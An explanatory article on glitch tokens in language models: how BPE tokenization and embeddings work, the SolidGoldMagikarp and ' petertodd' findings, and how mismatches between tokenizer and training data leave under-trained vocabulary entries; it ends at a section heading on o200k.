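# Glitch Tokens: Why Language Models Fail on Some Rare Vocabulary Entries

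## How a language model stores its vocabulary

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that the model cannot read, repeat or predict normally, usually because it almost never occurred in the text the model learned from. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which includes the leading space. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) identified it in GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of glitch tokens in the newer models GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

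A language model stores each vocabulary entry as a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for glitch tokens seem to lie in unusual places, and many attempts to explain or detect these tokens start from their positions. Whether a point's position helps explain the glitches depends on how text becomes tokens and what the model does with the points.

### Tokens and merges

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word, a symbol or a sequence of bytes. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. In GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries, " the" is number 262, " at" is 379 and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 43453. Later vocabularies are larger. The tokenizers compared in *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) include those for OpenAI's open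 model gpt-oss, with 199,998 entries, and Google's Gemma 3, with 262,144.

The usual way to build the list is byte-pair encoding (BPE), an old compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to splitting words. The algorithm starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token with the next free number, and repeats. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer*, work through a tiny case, the text "aaabdaaabac", which begins with a vocabulary of four letters:

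| Merge | New token | Text afterwards | Tokens in text | Vocabulary size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none yet | | a a a b d a a a b a c | 11 | 4 |
| a + a | aa | aa a b d aa a b a c | 9 | 5 |
| a + b | ab | aa ab d aa ab a c | 7 | 6 |
| aa + ab | aaab | aaab d aaab a c | 5 | 7 |

(Before the second merge, "aa" + "a" is exactly as frequent as "a" + "b", so a real tokenizer also needs a rule for ties.)

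BPE adds entries to the vocabulary and never removes any. After the third merge, "aa", "ab" and "b" are still in the vocabulary, although none of them remain in the text as separate tokens, because every occurrence has been merged into "aaab". The tokenizer can still produce them from new text, which it encodes by replaying the merges in the order it learned them. For example, it encodes "aab" as "aa" followed by "b". A model trained only on the merged text would have had no examples of either token.

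Sennrich and colleagues noticed in 2015 that merging can leave behind fragments that no longer appear on their own. In a footnote, they gave the example of "safeguar", which had merged into "safeguard" everywhere in their training text. They found no such fragments in their test data, but suggested undoing the merges if any appeared. GPT-2's vocabulary has many more chances to contain these fragments because it consists of 50,000 merges, the 256 possible bytes and one marker for the end of a text. Its entry 42089 is " TheNitrome" and entry 42090 is " TheNitromeFan", so the algorithm created the fragment and then merged it into the longer string in the next step. "GoldMagikarp" is also an entry, number 42202, about 1,250 places before " SolidGoldMagikarp".

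### Separate training for tokenizer and model

Everything so far happens before the language model exists. Karpathy and Turgutlu describe the tokenizer as completely separate from the model, with its own training stage and training text. Developers may deliberately make that text different from the model's, for example by including more Japanese so that Japanese takes up fewer tokens. Land and Bartolo (2024) write in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the tokenizer's training text should ideally represent the model's training data, but is typically smaller.

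Some developers train the tokenizer and the model on similar text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the tokenizers of LLaMA, Gemini, Nemotron and DeepSeek as trained on each model's own pretraining data. It also lists GPT-3, but adds in a footnote that GPT-3 reused GPT-2's tokenizer, which was trained on WebText, only one of GPT-3's sources.

Reuse of this kind is common. *Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) reports a broad consensus that a model and its tokenizer should learn from the same distribution of text, but it lists many models that borrowed a tokenizer, probably because designing and testing a new one is expensive. OPT and RoBERTa use GPT-2's. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2, a fully open model, took its vocabulary from cl100k, which OpenAI had made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the tokenizer's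 sample differs from the model's training text, a string can be frequent enough in the sample to get a number but hardly occur in the training text.

### From a token number to a probability

The model uses a token's number to look up one row of a large table. That row is the token's input vector (also called its input embedding), a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. In the smallest GPT-2 it has 768 entries. The entries start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. Later layers receive no other information about the token itself, so the model has access to the spelling of " SolidGoldMagikarp" only if training has encoded it in the input vector or in the layers that process it.

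The layers transform the input vectors step by step, mixing in information from earlier tokens in the text. After the last layer and a final rescaling, the model holds one vector for the current position, the final state $h$. To predict the next token, the model compares $h$ with a second set of learned vectors, one per vocabulary entry, the output vectors (or output embeddings). For token $i$ with output vector $w_i$ the score, or logit, is the dot product

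$$z_i = w_i \cdot h,$$

that is, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A few models, among them GPT-J, add a fixed number per token to this score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose that a model has only three tokens and two dimensions, and that its final state after the words "She fed the" is $h = (2, 1)$.

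| Token | Output vector | Logit | $e^{z}$ | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| " cat" | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 72.1% |
| " dog" | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 26.5% |
| " attRot" | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.37 | 1.3% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, while raising one logit by 1 relative to another multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e$, about 2.72. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so every token's logit, however rare the token, affects the probabilities of all the others at every position. A token with a zero output vector still gets some probability. If the output vector of " attRot" were (0, 0), its logit would be 0 and its probability would rise from 1.3% to 3.5%. To make a token very improbable, a model needs an output vector for it that points away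 from the final states the model usually produces.

### Tied and untied embeddings

The table of input vectors and the table of output vectors have the same shape. In Pythia 70M, a small open research model, they account for 73.4% of all parameters (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*). At 2.8 billion parameters, the share falls to about 9.2%. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended using one table for both jobs, which made models smaller and often better at prediction in their experiments. Embeddings that share a table are called tied.

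GPT-2 has tied embeddings. So do many recent small and medium-sized models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). Larger models, such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, more often have two separate tables. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings, and those with 8 billion or more have untied ones.

A token has one position in a tied model but two in an untied model, and these two need not resemble each other. For an untied model, a statement like "this token lies near the centre" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the table. GPT-J, a model from outside OpenAI with GPT-2's vocabulary, is untied, so a result for its input vectors does not automatically carry over to GPT-2.

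### Length, distance and centre

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries: $\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots}$. In the three-token example, " dog" has norm 1 and the other two have norm $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41.

Two measures of how far apart vectors lie are in common use. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the norm of the difference, $\|a - b\|$. Cosine distance ignores length and compares directions only:

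$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. It is 0 for two vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at a right angle and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It can differ greatly from Euclidean distance. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a cosine distance of 0 and a Euclidean distance of nearly 13.

Lopardo and colleagues compared the tied vectors in one version of OLMo-1B with the separate input and output vectors in an untied version. Because separately trained models use unrelated coordinates, they first fitted a linear map from one model's space to the other's. The tied vectors then had a mean cosine similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's output vectors and 0.525 to its input vectors. The two versions were trained on different editions of their dataset, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable,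 but GPT-Neo and Pythia gave the same ordering (0.637 for output and 0.507 for input). So a tied vector is mostly an output vector that also has to serve as an input, and its position probably reflects, in large part, how the model uses it for prediction.

The centroid of a set of vectors is their average, entry by entry. For the three output vectors above, it is (1/3, 2/3). A vector's norm is its distance from the origin, (0, 0), so the vector with the smallest norm may not be the one closest to the centroid. Here " dog" has the smallest norm, but " cat" is closest to the centroid, at a distance of 0.75 compared with 0.94 for " dog".

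A group of tokens within the vocabulary also has a centroid, and k-means clustering is a standard way to find such groups. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, k, often placed at random. It assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The resulting clusters can depend on the starting centres, but when Rumbelow and Watkins ran k-means on GPT token embeddings, many clusters of tokens with related meanings reappeared from different random starts. A cluster may have no token at or near its centre.

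### Glitch, under-trained and untrained tokens

The literature uses the word "glitch" in two senses. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens*, a short entry on the forum where Rumbelow and Watkins published, defines glitch tokens as those that cause anomalous output. Land and Bartolo describe them in their abstract as tokens that are nearly or entirely absent from the model's training. Separate terms avoid the muddle:

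- A *glitch token* makes the model misbehave in a stated test.
- An *under-trained token* occurred too rarely in training for the model to learn its vectors well.
- An *untrained token* never occurred in training at all.

"Glitch" can't just mean "rare", because then the claim that rarity causes glitches would be true by definition and nobody could test it. Land and Bartolo use "under-trained" for the tokens they look for, and reserve "untrained" for those that clear evidence shows never occurred in the training data. Such evidence is scarce because few developers publish token counts, but some cases are certain. UTF-8, the standard way of writing text as bytes, never uses the byte values from 0xF5 to 0xFF, so a token for one of them cannot occur in properly encoded text.

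Rarity and test failure overlap heavily in severe cases, but a token can fail a test without being rare. Land and Bartolo found that the start-of-text marker in AI21's Jamba model had plainly appeared in training, yet even prompts designed to elicit it never raised its probability above roughly one in a hundred million. Presumably the marker was common as an input but never the correct output. Other tokens fail spelling tests. Karpathy and Turgutlu show GPT-4 counting three letters "l" in ".DefaultCellStyle", which has four. The model receives the whole string as one number, so counting its letters would be difficult however often the token had appeared in training.

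The definition of a glitch token changes the count by more than an order of magnitude. Tang and colleagues label a token a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. They found that 22,026 of the 128,256 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 17.17%, are glitches. Land and Bartolo used a narrower definition, counting a token only if the model gave it a probability below 1% even when the prompt strongly called for it. They confirmed 556 such tokens, about 0.4%, in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. They tested only the 2,540 tokens whose vectors looked most suspicious, so they will have missed some, but most of the forty-fold gap must come from the difference in definitions.

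## The discovery of strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found glitch tokens by accident in January 2023, while building a tool that searches for the prompt most likely to make a language model produce a chosen word. Both were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

### Odd strings at the centres of clusters

The tool adapts a method for studying image classifiers, in which researchers start from random pixels and adjust them in small steps to make the classifier's score for a label such as "goldfish" as high as possible. Tokens can't be adjusted in small steps, because the vocabulary has nothing between " cat" and " dog". Rumbelow and Watkins therefore adjusted the input vectors, which can change gradually, and used constraints to keep them close to the vectors of real tokens.

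The search works only because tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together, as they did in the pair's k-means clusters. To identify each cluster's topic, the pair looked up the token nearest to its centroid, but that token was often unrelated to the rest of the cluster. The same few strings appeared in repeated runs, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and what looked like control characters.

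Most of these tokens were nearer to a cluster's centre than any other token was, yet did not belong to that cluster. This is possible because one token can be the nearest to many centres but belongs to only one cluster. The two researchers eventually connected the pattern with the tokens' distance from the centroid of the whole vocabulary, which differed between models.

Web searches for the strings gave them nothing substantial, so they asked ChatGPT. It treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute".

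Other people were noticing the same behaviour. *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) is a Twitter thread from three days before Rumbelow and Watkins published. In it, one user reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, an instruction-following GPT-3 model, very reliably gave "distribute", while the slightly older text-davinci-002 gave "disperse". They used such differences to work out which instruction-following models came from which base model.

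### From 50,257 tokens to 374

ChatGPT was hard to experiment on because it had no adjustable settings and changed from day to day. Rumbelow and Watkins switched to davinci-instruct-beta, another GPT-3 model that follows instructions, and set its temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is. At 0 the model should always pick the highest-scoring token and so give the same answer every time, but its answers often varied when the prompt contained one of these tokens.

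They wrote twelve versions of one request, which *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) lists in full. All are close to "Please can you repeat back the string '...' to me?" Small changes mattered a great deal: moving "please", or replacing single quotation marks with double ones, could produce a completely different answer. The screening of the whole vocabulary then went as follows:

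1. They put all 50,257 tokens into "Please repeat" prompts and ran them through davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0.
2. They compared the answers with the tokens by pattern matching, ignoring such things as quotation marks and capital letters. This cleared the vast majority and left a few thousand suspects.
3. They grouped the suspects into lists of 50 and asked ChatGPT to repeat each list as accurately as possible, which left 374 tokens, or 0.74% of the vocabulary.
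4. They divided the 374 into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones.

The "merely confused" tokens are mostly the ends of familiar words. ChatGPT returned "bsite" as "website", "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics". These fragments presumably appear fairly often in the training text, but nearly always after the same few letters. Both models could easily produce them as part of the longer word.

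The "truly weird" group includes " SolidGoldMagikarp", " petertodd", "SpaceEngineers" and "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint". Rumbelow and Watkins soon extended their published list to 141 entries, including 24 control characters, which are invisible codes that ordinary text rarely contains. The groups overlap, since " Leilan" and "aterasu" appear both on the extended list and among the 241 "merely confused" tokens.

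The list of 374 tokens includes only those that failed with two different models, so it would have left out any that only davinci-instruct-beta got wrong. Rumbelow and Watkins also gave ChatGPT each suspect token alongside 49 others, which is a different task from repeating one string. They described their search as "somewhat ad hoc" and offered the list as a starting point, so the counts are best read as preliminary.

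### What the models produced instead

ChatGPT usually just stalled, often straight after an opening quotation mark. For a few tokens it gave a substitute, such as "182" for " TheNitromeFan". The outputs of davinci-instruct-beta were much more varied:

| Symptom | Token in the prompt | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | "StreamerBot" | "I don't know what you're talking about" |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
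| Substitution | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Naming another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| Spelling | "SpaceEngineers" | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" |
| Unrelated remark | " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." |

Rumbelow and Watkins published striking examples and almost no frequencies, so their examples show the range of failures but not how common each kind was. Their one estimate is that " newcom" appeared in about 15% of the many thousands of completions they generated, in sentences such as "You said ' newcom'". This is an ordinary token, the start of "newcomer", that GPT models repeat without trouble. The fragments "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" also recurred, less often. One reader suggested that a program for trimming words to their stems had put such fragments into the training text. Even if so, it is unclear why prompts with glitch tokens should produce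 them.

The substitution seems to begin when the model reads the token, before it starts to write an answer. When another reader asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with " SolidGoldMagikarp", it listed "Disperse", "Allocate", "Circulate" and similar words, roughly what one would expect for "distribute". Somebody in the Twitter thread asked for the cosine similarity between the two tokens, which would have been a good test, but OpenAI had not published GPT-3's embeddings.

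The model had clearly learned something correct about other tokens. The same reader's prompt for " gmaxwell", the handle of a Bitcoin developer, returned "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin". When asked to repeat "TPPStreamerBot", davinci-instruct-beta once returned "The string is 'TPP practition'", which has the correct first three letters. So at least some of these tokens are under-trained rather than untrained, and their vectors carry some information about meaning or spelling.

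The cases in which one glitch token led to another are only weak evidence that the model could write these tokens, because it can also write the string "SpaceEngineers" by combining several smaller, ordinary tokens. A printed completion shows only the string, not which tokens the model used.

Rumbelow and Watkins also tried the same prompts on two sizes of GPT-2 and on GPT-J. These models almost never repeated the strings, but nobody had trained them to follow instructions, so that result means little. In a fairer test, which gave them three worked examples first, they still did worse on these strings than on ordinary words. Their evasive replies were blander than GPT-3's and often apologetic, although the largest GPT-2 sometimes produced lines like "I am the one who is the most powerful in the world."

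### The proposed cause

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, as "a possible, partial explanation", that the tokenizer had learned its vocabulary from raw scraped web text, while OpenAI had curated the model's training text more heavily. Many of the strings look like pieces of online shops' internal pages, Reddit threads or game logs. Curation may have removed such material, leaving the strings almost absent from the model's training text. Rumbelow and Watkins had neither of OpenAI's datasets, so they inferred this from what the strings looked like.

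Small spelling changes can make the failure disappear, which supports the idea that the fault lies with the token. In Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023), reporters found that ChatGPT repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly but turned "TheNitromeFan" into "182". Watkins told them that the models also coped when he changed a single letter or the capitalisation. The tokenizer has no single entry for a changed spelling, so it splits the name into smaller pieces that appeared often in training. The failure occurs when the whole name is encoded as one token that rarely appeared in training, not simply because the name is unfamiliar.

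The evidence that a token's unusual position among the embeddings caused the failures was indirect. The pair found the strange tokens in the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, but they saw the insults and most of the other odd answers in GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whose embeddings they could not examine. These models had the same vocabulary (apart from some padding in GPT-J) but separately trained vectors. Unusual positions in one model had therefore helped the pair find tokens that failed in another. This would be expected if rarity in training caused both the unusual positions and the failures, even if the positions did not cause the failures.

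Rumbelow and Watkins wrote that they had no good argument for why rarely seen tokens should gather near the centroid, and in the largest GPT-2 model the same tokens tended to lie far from it. They also could not account for " newcom". Rumbelow told Vice that rarity "doesn't really fully explain the extent of the weirdness". Rarity can explain why a model fails to repeat a string, but not why one failure is an insult and another a spelling exercise. Some of the evasions, such as "I can't hear you", are what one might expect if the model treated the quotation marks as nearly empty.

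### The case of " petertodd"

The token " petertodd" attracted more speculation than any other. Watkins had been ending his prompts with "back to me." When he changed this to "back to me immediately!" for " petertodd", davinci-instruct-beta spelled out "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!" in capitals separated by hyphens. Watkins recalled in *' petertodd''s last stand* (Watkins, 2024) that the prompt produced this about half the time and a long repetition of the letter "n" the other half. The same wording produced nothing noteworthy with any other glitch token.

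*The ' petertodd' phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) collects many more outputs, some with controls. Watkins asked text-davinci-003 what you get "when you cross petertodd with language", and about 35% of the answers mentioned artificial intelligence. The figure was about 4% for the invented name "petertogg" and 6% for " gmaxwell", so the token had an effect of its own, at least on that prompt.

He also made 2,000 requests for a poem about " petertodd". Of the poems, 1,042 mentioned " Leilan", another glitch token and the name of a character in a Japanese mobile game. Only twelve mentioned " petertodd" (0.6%, though Watkins gives 6%).

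Different models associated the token with different kinds of character. When asked 250 times for the most closely related figure in the Bible, davinci-instruct-beta named Satan 75 times, more than anyone else, while text-davinci-003 usually named the priest Melchizedek. When the question was about Star Wars, davinci-instruct-beta most often named the villain Darth Sidious, and text-davinci-003 most often named the polite robot C-3PO.

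Watkins then suggested that GPT-3 had learned directions in its embedding space for two Jungian archetypes, a "Shadow/Trickster hybrid" and the "Great Mother Goddess", and that " petertodd" and " Leilan" happened to lie close to them. He called this hypothesis "admittedly vague" and left open whether it came from pareidolia, the tendency to see meaningful patterns in noise. He could not measure any such direction without GPT-3's embeddings.

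Much of the material has more ordinary sources. " Leilan" is part of the name of Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria, and Watkins thought that archaeological writing probably linked the token to Mesopotamian goddesses. Of 500 text-davinci-003 completions of "Leilan is the archetype of", 87% mentioned Mesopotamia. A token with few training examples could easily take on the associations of the few texts it appeared in.

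Many of the prompts also invited grand answers, for example by introducing " petertodd" as a deity. A reader of *SolidGoldMagikarp II* tested for this effect. The reader had told GPT-3 that a list of glitch tokens was a coded language and asked for a sentence in which the language's inventor described itself. The answer began "I am a powerful being". When the reader ran the same prompt without any list of tokens, the model wrote "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential", so the tone had come from the request. The mythology spread anyway, and by late 2024 there was enough "lore" about the two tokens for the newsletter Religion Watch to cover it in *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025).

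### The change of February 2023

On 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, ChatGPT stopped failing on these tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, while davinci-instruct-beta still gave strange answers. OpenAI did not respond to Vice's request for comment on the original findings.

Watkins later doubted that there had been a patch. He now thinks it likely that OpenAI switched ChatGPT at about that date from the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to a newer one of about 100,000. The new vocabulary would probably split " petertodd" into " pet", "erto" and "dd", three tokens that the model had seen often in training. This fits what users saw when ChatGPT began to write bland verse about the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd. In the misspelling tests, too, the problem disappeared once the string no longer had its own token.

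The new models still had trouble with some strings. A few months later, Willison described in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* how GPT-4 read that string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". He attributed this to the string having a single token of its own. He also credited the prompt engineer Riley Goodside with using the name "glitch tokens" for such tokens, which Rumbelow and Watkins had at first called "weird", "forbidden" or "unspeakable".

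The term "unspeakable" turned out to be too strong. In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta answered every request to repeat "?????-?????-" with the same obscene insult, and Watkins wrongly concluded that it could not repeat the string. When he ran the prompt again at the end of the year, the model repeated the string correctly in about 97% of attempts and gave the insult in the other 3%. OpenAI had evidently changed the model, but Watkins could not find out how or why, and on 4 January 2024 the company shut down all its GPT-3 models.

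## How a string enters the vocabulary and is then rarely seen in training

Developers often publish a model's tokenizer even when they keep the training text secret. The tokenizer files contain the vocabulary and the order of the merges, and an auditor can use these to find many under-trained tokens before looking at the model. Some of these tokens cannot occur in properly encoded text. For the rest, the auditor has to work out what text put the string in the vocabulary and whether the model probably trained on similar text.

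### Decoding and re-encoding every token

The quickest check is a round trip through the tokenizer. For each number in the vocabulary:

1. Decode the number to its string.
2. Encode that string again.
3. Compare the result with the original number.

Land and Bartolo call a token unreachable if decoding it to a string and encoding that string gives a different token ID, or several, because ordinary text should never produce such a token. For example, Stability AI's StableLM 2 uses a modified copy of OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits, but it kept cl100k's tokens for longer numbers. The token "411" should therefore be unreachable, since encoding the string "411" should give "4", "1" and "1". When Land and Bartolo first ran the test, these tokens passed because of a mistake in the tokenizer's configuration, although the model's weights showed that they were untrained.

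Most unreachable tokens come from such mistakes or from clashes between learned tokens and ones that developers added by hand. In Cohere's Command R models, over 1,400 hand-added emoji are unreachable and, judging by the weights, all untrained. OLMo's tokenizer has more than 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, because hand-added tokens for runs of spaces take precedence over them. Yet many of these combinations appear in the token counts for OLMo's training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in a software library, so the tokenizer that prepared the training text evidently behaved differently from the one they tested. An auditor should therefore run the tokenizer version that the developers used for training, if it is still available.

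The test doesn't work on tokens that contain only part of a character. UTF-8 writes most characters outside basic English as two to four bytes, and a token for only some of those bytes has no string to encode. Passing the test also doesn't show that a token is common, since the rare token " SolidGoldMagikarp" passes.

### Unused bytes and placeholders

A vocabulary that starts from all 256 possible bytes contains 13 untrained tokens, because 13 byte values never appear in UTF-8 text. The Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral tokenizers include a token for every byte as well as tokens for ordinary characters, so the byte token for a letter like "A" duplicates the letter's own token and is never used.

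Leaving bytes out of the vocabulary can also cause problems. The tokenizer of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, lacks the byte 0xF1, which UTF-8 uses. When that byte appears in a text, the tokenizer replaces it with the end-of-text marker, which is arguably worse than having an unused token.

Developers also add placeholders on purpose. GPT-J has 143 dummy tokens, which Rumbelow and Watkins say bring the vocabulary to 50,400, a number that is easier to divide. Jamba has 1,542 untrained special tokens. Developers can give placeholders a meaning later without changing the tokenizer. But a token whose name suggests an unused placeholder may still have been trained. Land and Bartolo expected tokens for masking out words to be unused, but found that they had often occurred in training, probably because guides and code about language models contain them as plain text.

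### Pieces that merging leaves behind

Watkins and Rumbelow (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, tried to trace the origins of 140 glitch tokens and expected " practition" to remain a mystery. It looks like an ordinary piece of English, and nothing connected it with the computer games and web shops behind many of the others. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024) solved the problem by counting tokens in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text:

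| Token | Number | Occurrences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| " practition" | 17629 | 13 |
| " practitioners" | 24068 | 14,646 |
| " practitioner" | 32110 | 9,942 |

If the tokenizer's sample resembled OpenWebText, " practition" occurred about 24,600 times when BPE created it, nearly always before "er" or "ers". BPE then merged 14,646 of those occurrences into " practitioners", leaving 9,955, and later merged another 9,942 into " practitioner". Only 13 occurrences remained, about one in 1,900 of the original number, but " practition" stayed in the vocabulary.

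The remaining 13 are mostly misspellings, unusual forms such as "practitioning", and words that a line break had cut in two. One of them, " practitionerr", puzzled the post's author because it contains " practitioner", but the tokenizer splits it into " practition" and "err". The tokenizer applies merges in order, and "err" is number 8056, so it joins those three letters long before it reaches the merge for " practitioner". By then, no separate "er" is left to attach to " practition".

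Other common words leave similar pieces. "ortunately" occurs 14 times in OpenWebText, while "Fortunately" occurs 15,667 times and " fortunately" 10,768 times. " behavi" occurs 65 times and " behavior" more than 20,000. According to the post, "ortunately" also behaved like a glitch token in GPT-2, but " volunte", with 34 occurrences, did not. A few dozen examples might be enough for GPT-2 to learn a token tolerably well, though two tokens are too few to locate a threshold.

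These pieces can come from ordinary training data. " practition" is also in the vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and any BPE tokenizer trained on enough English is likely to produce something like it.

### Gaps between token numbers

An auditor without the training text can get a hint from the token numbers. BPE always merges the most frequent pair, so the numbers run roughly from the most frequent tokens to the least. Suppose a piece occurs $f$ times when BPE creates it, and a share $s$ of those occurrences lies inside one longer token, its parent. BPE creates the parent once $sf$ is the highest count remaining, which leaves $(1-s)f$ occurrences of the piece. If $s$ is close to 1, BPE creates the parent almost immediately, and almost none of the piece's occurrences remain. A small gap between the token numbers of a piece and its parent therefore suggests that the piece may be rare in training.

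The counts in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* show where this works and where it fails:

| Piece | Parent | Gap | Count of piece | Count of parent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| " TheNitrome" | " TheNitromeFan" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "oreAndOnline" | "InstoreAndOnline" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "InstoreAndOnline" | "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "oreAnd" | "oreAndOnline" | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| "Nitrome" | " TheNitrome" | 23 | 8 | 0 |
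| "ertodd" | " petertodd" | 963 | 125 | 29 |
| "GoldMagikarp" | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 1,251 | 0 | 0 |
| " practition" | " practitioners" | 6,439 | 13 | 14,646 |

The slightly larger gaps of 21 and 23 are consistent with pieces that also appeared in other text. Nitrome is a games company, and "oreAnd" occurs in function names such as "IgnoreAndReturn".

However, a piece with a wide gap can still be rare. " practition" has the widest gap in the table but almost never appears in encoded text, because two parents divided its occurrences between them. The plural accounted for only about 60% of those occurrences, so it entered the vocabulary much later, and the singular then took nearly all the rest. To catch such cases, an auditor would have to add up the occurrences of all of a piece's parents, or simply encode a large sample of text and count how often the piece appears.

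The gap of 1,251 for "GoldMagikarp" has another cause, probably the leading space in the full token. The name often appears on Reddit as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", which contains "GoldMagikarp" but not the full name with a space before it. The full token therefore had a lower count than the piece and got a later number. The post suggests instead that more of this user's Reddit posts reached the tokenizer later on, but BPE counts pairs over its whole sample at every step, so the order of the posts should make no difference.

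### Repetitive text in the tokenizer's sample

Leftover pieces can explain " TheNitrome" but not " TheNitromeFan", which is not part of any longer token. Some text in the tokenizer's sample must have contained that string very often. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* identifies likely sources for most of the 140 tokens:

- **Reddit's counting forum.** Members of r/counting post ever larger whole numbers, and a chart called the "Hall of Counters" ranks the most prolific. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " Adinida" and " Smartstocks" are all names of counters. So is davidjl123, which became the token " davidjl" because GPT-2's tokenizer separates letters from digits before it merges anything.
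- **The internal code of online shops.** "quickShipAvailable", "inventoryQuantity" and the "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" family all occur in the source of a page selling what seems to be an ivory or champagne dress.
- **Game files and logs.** Ten tokens come from the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program. "ForgeModLoader" and "MpServer" occur in Minecraft logs, and "PsyNetMessage" in logs from the football game Rocket League.
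- **A Japanese mobile game.** " Leilan", " Skydragon" and several others are characters or terms from Puzzle & Dragons. Three tokens for parts of the Japanese word for "thirty-one" apparently go back to a promotion in the game for the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

Watkins and Rumbelow found most of these sources by searching the web for the strings. A search can find a page that contains a string, but it can't prove that the tokenizer's sample included that page or one like it. They found no exact match for "assetsadobe" and guessed that it was connected with Adobe's design software. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* gives a better explanation. In OpenWebText, the string is nearly always the start of a web address for photographs on nature.org, the Nature Conservancy's site. The token's number is 41382, and "natureconservancy" is 41380. Two strings that appear on the same pages will have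 similar counts and so similar numbers. Neighbouring numbers are weaker evidence that two strings appear on the same pages, since the tokens may have nothing in common except their frequency.

BPE counts occurrences rather than documents, so one very repetitive page can add as much to a string's count as thousands of ordinary pages. GPT-2's vocabulary contains strings of alternating "Ã" and "Â", a typical product of faulty text conversion, in lengths of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 characters. The lengths double because each merge joins two copies of the previous token. The 64-character version occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, all on archive.org. One page there has 200,000 such characters in a row, enough for 3,125 copies of the token, so three pages like it could account for nearly the whole count.

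Land and Bartolo could check the cause directly for StarCoder2 because the project behind the model had published the tokenizer's training data. Several long tokens made of placeholder Latin without spaces come from one document that repeats the same string to demonstrate the maximum length of variable names in Java. Tokens such as "BjKPZFq" come from another single document, which contains encoded binary data. The token "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German, comes from one source file that lists solutions to a Wordle game by dialect. These strings may rarely appear anywhere else, so a model could be trained on billions of other documents without learning the tokens.

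Mismatches can also arise when developers clean the same documents in different ways. GPT-2's tokens for the tab and the carriage return, a character that Windows programs put at the end of each line, appear untrained. Land and Bartolo suspect that developers processed the text differently for training than for use. In Mistral's models, most under-trained tokens are runs of punctuation ending in a carriage return, which fits the same explanation. The Yi tokenizer contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because line breaks written as a backslash and an "n" lost their backslashes in the tokenizer's sample.

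### Gambling and adult-site tokens in o200k

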